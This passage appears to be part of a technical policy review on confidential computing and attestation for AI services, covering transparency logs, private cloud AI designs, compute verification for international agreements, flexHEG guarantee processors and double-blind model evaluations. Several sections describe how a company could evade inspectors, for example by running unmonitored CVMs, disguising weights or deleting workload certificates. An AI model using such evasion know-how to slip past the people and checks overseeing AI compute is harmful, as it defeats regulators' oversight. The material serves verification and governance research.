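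The most useful idea for outsiders is that other organisations could validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. If a patients' group or an auditor ran the key server for the hospital's data, Anthropic couldn't approve a new build for that data on its own. Anthropic has also considered having the loader require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model, which would be directly relevant to the regulator's question about filters. It presented all of this as early research and said it was too soon to predict what products might follow.

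### Publishing what the servers may run

If only the provider and its verifier know the list of approved measurements, the provider can add a special build for one customer and remove it the next day without other users knowing. A transparency log makes these changes visible because clients accept a measurement only after the provider has recorded it publicly.

Such a log usually arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the one that protects the weights on disk, and the log's operator signs the root. To show a client that build H is in the log, the operator supplies the few hashes that connect the entry to the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. A second proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so the operator can't delete one without detection.

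The operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to the hospital. Clients and independent observers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. Someone could also still publish malicious software. The log would keep a lasting record of it, but that deters a provider only if somebody reads the entries and asks about the unexplained ones. This is easiest when each entry links to source code that anyone can rebuild.

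A public log can also protect the hospital's own archive of accepted evidence. Someone who steals a signing key in March could produce reports that appear to date from January, so the hospital should record hashes of the archive in a public log as the archive grows.

### Keeping the operator from choosing the machine

A perfect log doesn't stop a provider from sending a chosen user to the one machine whose secrets it has extracted, a danger Glaze raised in *Move fast, make shit*.

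One defence is to hide the user's identity from whoever does the routing. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple sends requests to Private Cloud Compute, the service behind Apple Intelligence, through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the user's network address but can't read the request, and Apple's servers process the request without receiving the address. An attacker has to compromise both the relay and Apple's servers to link a request to an address.

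Suppose one server in 1,000 is compromised and the router assigns requests at random. A single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised server. But if a hospital sends 1,000 separately routed requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one will reach it, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Anonymous routing makes it hard for an attacker to collect all of one user's prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that every prompt stays safe.

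Anonymity also works less well for a hospital than for a phone user. The provider has to bill the hospital, and a request that contains the hospital's name identifies it to a compromised server. Anonymous access tokens can separate payment from use, but attackers can steal them. *OpenPcc* cites a 2026 attack that stole tokens from Apple Intelligence.

### Five systems compared

The table covers four services and one research prototype:

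| System | What is published | Who can check it | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server images, in a transparency log, and part of the source | The user's device checks each server; researchers can inspect the images | Much of the source and build process; the design of Apple's chips |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Two audit reports | The app checks that Cloudflare has signed the measurement; Meta's auditors saw the source | The model weights and prompts; outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the images at the last review |
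| Google Private AI Compute | A description of the design | The user's device checks the server | The binaries and the source; Google's TPU chips |
| Tinfoil | Source, a reproducible image, and measurements in a public log | Anyone can rebuild the image; the client checks each connection | The billing system outside the CVM; the chip makers' firmware |
| *OpenPcc* | Source for a prototype and its expected measurements | Anyone with suitable hardware can rebuild and run it | The chip makers' firmware |

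Tinfoil and the prototype give outsiders the most material they can check. *OpenPcc* compares six earlier designs and finds that none offers a complete service that others can rebuild and run, but the comparison leaves out Tinfoil, which already publishes a reproducible image. The prototype is far from being a public service and has been tested on one computer with one GPU.

The main weakness of Apple's own servers is that Apple designs the chip, certifies its keys and runs the service. Researchers can examine the published images, but they depend on Apple's hardware to report which image is running. The plan to run some Apple Intelligence features on NVIDIA GPUs could change this, since another company would vouch for part of the hardware.

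Google's system is harder to classify. *OpenPcc* criticises Google for being both the operator and the root of trust, but its summary table gives Google full marks for separating the two. The system uses AMD processors and Google's TPUs, so AMD vouches for the processors and Google for the TPUs. Who signs matters less while the software stays closed.

WhatsApp's users benefit from Cloudflare's signature and from audits that found serious flaws before launch, including NCC Group's, published in August 2025. But a dispute about the connection itself remains unresolved, and it affects users more directly than whether the images are reproducible. A careful user would wait for Meta to show that it has fixed the connection's binding before sending anything very sensitive.

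Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical method, would avoid the need to trust any chip by letting a server calculate with data that it can't decrypt. *OpenPcc* reports that one such system, THOR, produces about 0.2 tokens per second, against 88 for its own prototype. An answer of 100 tokens would take THOR more than eight minutes, so for now a private conversation with a large model requires either a TEE or a computer of one's own.

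### When an app does the checking

A doctor won't read a processor's quote, so software has to check it and show the result, perhaps as a green tick. The doctor then relies on whoever wrote that software and whoever can update it.

A web page is the weakest place to run the check. The provider's server sends the page's code on each visit, so a dishonest provider could send one doctor a version that skips the check and shows the tick anyway. Web pages also can't inspect the keys of the browser's TLS connection, so a page has to encrypt each prompt to the CVM's attested key, as the prototype's client does.

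An installed app is better, especially if its publisher records every version in a transparency log. Researchers can then examine the same file the doctor uses, and a special version made for one doctor would appear in the log. Automatic updates remain a risk unless the hospital installs only versions its reviewer has read.

The tick also hides decisions that the hospital might have made differently. If the app used the prototype's policy, it would show the same tick for patched firmware and firmware with a published flaw. A good app would let an expert see the software version, the firmware's status and the age of the evidence, and save the evidence.

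People without expertise can benefit from other people's checks, as long as the operator can't tell who is checking. Suppose one client in 1,000 belongs to a researcher who independently checks everything. An operator who gives a malicious build to 5,000 random users has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every researcher, since $0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$, but a 99.9% chance if only one random user receives it. Volunteers can therefore protect the public against mass surveillance, but a person the operator has singled out needs the log, the anonymous routing and a client that the operator didn't write.

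## Extending the check from one machine to a whole data center

The hospital cares about the CVM that receives its prompts, but a regulator may also need to know what the company's other computers are doing. Gloria Z points out that even if every CVM the regulator contacts runs an evaluated model behind a safety filter, the hypervisor could start a second, unmonitored CVM on the same machine. The hardware isolates CVMs from each other, so the approved CVM produces the same evidence whether or not the second one exists.

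If the approved CVM holds all of a server's GPUs, a second CVM on that server can use only the CPU. But the company could shut down the approved CVM after the check and start another in its place, or use a server that the regulator has never contacted.

### Accurate, compliant and complete

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually start with declarations, as nuclear inspections do. A company or state reports its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. One entry might record that a particular server used model M to turn input X into output Y at a given time, with hashes in place of the contents. Inspectors must then verify that the entries are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing.

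Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the search for missing work into two tasks, because a company could hide work on a known cluster or hide a whole cluster. Attestation helps much more with declared work than with hidden work:

| What inspectors must establish | How a company could cheat | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
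| Declared work happened as declared | Name one model and run another | Signed hashes of the program and, if the program checks them, the weights |
| Declared work follows the rules | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval | Evidence that an approved filter or test program ran; people still have to judge whether it is adequate |
| Known clusters do no undeclared work | Run an approved CVM for the check and something else afterwards | Evidence only from the CVMs that answer, at the time they answer |
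| No hidden clusters exist | Divert chips to an unregistered building | Nothing, because inspectors can't challenge a chip they don't know about |

A company that wants to break the rules will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a system's chance of catching a violation is about that of its weakest part. Better attestation of declared work would add little if the company could easily do the forbidden work elsewhere.

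### What 1% of a data center can do

Gloria Z's post, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how small the hidden part can be. Take a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, and suppose that 1% of this capacity is undeclared:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.01 = 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

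The target of $10^{24}$ operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty MIRI has proposed. The post rounds the time to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. It assumes the hidden GPUs run nonstop at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

To keep hidden work below the threshold even if it ran at full speed for a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data center's capacity. With 100,000 GPUs, that margin would be 0.03%. Repairs and idle time could easily exceed either figure, so inspectors would need accurate records of when each GPU was out of use.

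### A signed certificate for every workload

Baker and colleagues propose that the chips themselves keep these records in the form of workload certificates. A certificate could show that a company trained a model with particular code and data, or that a particular model generated an answer. It would work roughly as follows:

1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights and data will be in memory or network traffic.
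2. Approved system software on the cluster compares this declaration with the code and with the data that the chips actually process.
3. The software runs any required tests on the model, or signs a log so that inspectors can run the tests later inside a TEE.
4. The chips sign the certificate.

The second step has to examine what happens inside the cluster, because the software can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster at the end of training is the trained model. A company could disguise forbidden weights as harmless output.

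The company might also delete a certificate it doesn't want inspectors to see. To catch this, each chip could store a count of the certificates it has issued, which inspectors would compare with the number they received. Inspectors could also add up the computing time recorded in the certificates. If 10,000 GPUs ran for 30 days, the certificates should account for 7.2 million GPU-hours. If they accounted for only 7.128 million, the company would have to explain the missing 72,000 GPU-hours, or 1%.

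All of this requires the approved software to be present all the time. Secure boot can help by stopping the chips from starting any other system software, though by itself it proves nothing to outsiders. Many chips let their owner turn secure boot off, so Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes the option, or a counter that advances whenever a chip runs without approved software.

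Inspectors could also send challenges at random times and demand an answer before the company could restart the approved software. If the servers spend 1% of their time on undeclared work, 300 such challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one server doing it, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. This method fails if the company has stolen an attestation key and can answer for a machine that is doing undeclared work.

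A limited, open-source version of workload certificates already exists. The full version depends on recognising models and data that a company is trying to disguise, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. They also doubt that current chips are secure enough. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Replacing four million H100s because of a hardware flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

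### Checks that don't rely on the company's chips

For this reason, Baker and colleagues pair the certificates with checks that use separate equipment.

Inspectors can rerun randomly chosen pieces of declared work on computers that both sides have secured, and check whether the results are approximately the same. This exposes many false declarations. However, a company might construct code and data that reproduce a result it never obtained in the declared way, and researchers don't yet know which extra tests would rule this out. Rerunning declared work also can't reveal undeclared work, because inspectors choose what to rerun from the company's declarations.

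Gloria Z describes a version that partly fills this gap. All encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The company must show that each selected packet belongs to work it already declared, then repeat that work inside a CVM. Researchers have tried such methods with a small model on a processor, but not yet with a frontier model in a working data center.

Devices called network taps could record samples of the data that servers exchange. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a small fraction of the data. Confidential computing also encrypts much of this traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could disclose the keys to chips it supervises, or leave confidential computing off during normal operation. Turning it off would remove the protection the hospital relies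 on, so a regulator that wants both privacy and network inspection would need a secure way to share the keys.

Power meters avoid this conflict because they don't read data. Inspectors estimate how much time and electricity the declared jobs should need, then look for an excess. In research that Ansari reviews, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, partly from power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests cooperated, though, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a company that disguises its work. Ansari also found no published rate of false alarms for detecting training from power use. Without one, it is hard to see how a building-wide meter could reliably reveal 100 hidden GPUs among 10,000.

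Inspectors can test a GPU's memory more directly by having it run a quick calculation that uses the declared weights. If another model has replaced those weights in memory, the GPU can't return the result in time. Inspectors could also fill most of a cluster's spare memory with random data and ask for it back, which would leave little room for a second model during the test.

None of these tests would find a secret data center. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that each is where its owner says it is. Satellite images could supplement this tracking. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies can help with every part of the task. These methods are available soonest because they need no new hardware, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and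 how loyal those people are to the company or state.

Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: the chips' own security features, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, and these three sources of human information. They conclude that states could eventually use all six as largely independent ways to check an agreement. But they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so a government that wanted to start now would depend mainly on the human sources.

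### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which a small dedicated chip, the "guarantee processor", monitors each AI chip and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and signs only the verdict, so the company doesn't have to reveal its model or data.

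As Petrie and Aarne point out, a TEE makes it harder to falsify the record of a job but doesn't stop a company from running other software that keeps no record. In the strongest version of flexHEG, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor could therefore count the work of a second CVM along with that of the approved one, and inspectors wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's own record of its work. The network card is a promising place for the guarantee processor because much of this data already passes through the card and operators can replace it.

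The guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, so its designers could publish the whole design without revealing a chip maker's trade secrets. Its rules could change, but only with the approval of parties named in advance. If the processor is used only to verify past work, its enclosure only has to reveal tampering. To guarantee future behaviour, it would also have to disable the AI chip before an attacker could get around the rules.

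Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for chips with the system built in. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, this process would finish in late 2028 by the shortest estimates. In April 2026, Ansari still classed this type of monitoring as an idea that needs research and has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but that is only a small part of the design.

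Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could also detach it more easily. Ansari also objects that the device would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has established how much it would slow the AI chip if all data had to pass through it. The enclosure is also hard to build. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for tamper protection. All were specialised security modules, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat.

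The political objection is that whoever controls the rules might use a device meant to block forbidden work to block a rival's legitimate work. Requiring several parties to approve each change to the rules reduces this danger. A version that only reports violations mostly avoids it, and so seems better to develop first.

States would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would then not be enough to let someone break the rules. In their example, the extra hardware raises the cost of these protections from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give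 wrong answers.

### Trials with outside evaluators

Evaluators have begun to use attested evidence, though only for declared work on single machines. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the most important trial so far. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that normally either outside evaluators have to show the developer their test questions or the developer has to give them its weights. If the questions leak into training data, later scores mean little.

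In the trial, two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google didn't see their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

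*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a model inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The developer or the evaluator starts the CVM, and both check its attestation evidence. The developer then sends the weights, and the evaluator sends the questions. Nothing runs until both have approved the code. Either party can hide part of its code if that part is restricted to approved functions that can't send data out. When the test ends, the results go to the agreed recipients and the CVM shuts down.

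The whole evaluation ran on one H100 and an Intel TDX processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues report that it succeeded but don't give the model's scores or the number of questions. The trial therefore shows that the procedure works with a real company's secret model, but it provides little evidence about how safe that model is.

It also fell short of the design. Google couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the software that runs Gemini, so the evaluators couldn't inspect or restrict all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact system image, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, so Google supplied the model and the cloud and also checked the evidence. The setup protects well against test questions leaking into training data by accident, but a regulator that suspected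 Google of cheating would need an independent verifier and code that it could inspect in full.

Even so, the trial was a clear advance on a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software both used. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the pilot, which was run with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute and used a public model in place of a secret one. Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2 and the test had five questions. Another prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The Pour Demain trial that McCann-Sayles and Verma reported in June 2026 was larger, with eight GPUs, but it also covered only one machine.

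Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than slower computation does. A regulator that had to repeat this work for every new build would need many reviewers or would have to check only major releases.

Public bodies could use the same method for decisions as well as safety tests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that an agency that scores grant applications with AI keep a signed record linking each original application to the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeals board could then check that the agency used the declared model and rules, without learning their contents. The record wouldn't show that the score was fair. The paper describes the design but doesn't report a trial of it.

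### What laws and voluntary schemes ask for

The main AI rules that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 rely on companies to report their own computing use. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above a threshold. The UK relies on developers to voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test their models. Ansari found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check whether the reported figures were accurate or complete.

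US export controls on advanced chips have a similar gap. They work only if someone can tell where the chips go after sale and who uses them, but according to Ansari, the controls provide no way to find this out.

A newer US scheme, set up by an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. On 9 September, a coalition urged President Trump to release the framework behind these reviews, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The framework was still confidential then, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it involved asking companies for attested evidence.

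The British government has asked for advice about protecting AI infrastructure. The Confidential Computing Consortium's reply lists remote attestation and controlled release of keys among the protections that operators increasingly use. The consortium represents companies that sell this technology, and the government's request doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

A regulator could reasonably start by requiring attested evidence with safety test results, since the Google trial shows this is feasible. A limit on total computing is much harder to enforce this way, because inspectors would also need to know that the reports covered all the work.

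### Commercial products and rival states

Gloria Z is hopeful that private AI services will supply much of what regulators need. Companies already pay for confidential virtual machines (CVMs), published measurements and client software because customers want privacy. Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud, for example, combines security hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. An auditor can run the same check as a customer, and a government could then require every chip in a data center to pass it. This seems more realistic than persuading companies to install equipment that only a regulator wants.

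Aarne and Petrie doubt that such products would satisfy states that distrust each other. Commercial designers plan for attackers weaker than a hostile state and hurry to release their chips before competitors do. Buyers also can't easily judge how secure the chips are.

Petrie and Aarne think records based on trusted execution environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. A government can also question employees, enter buildings and punish false declarations. Between rival states, these records could serve as a temporary measure while engineers develop hardware that both sides trust.
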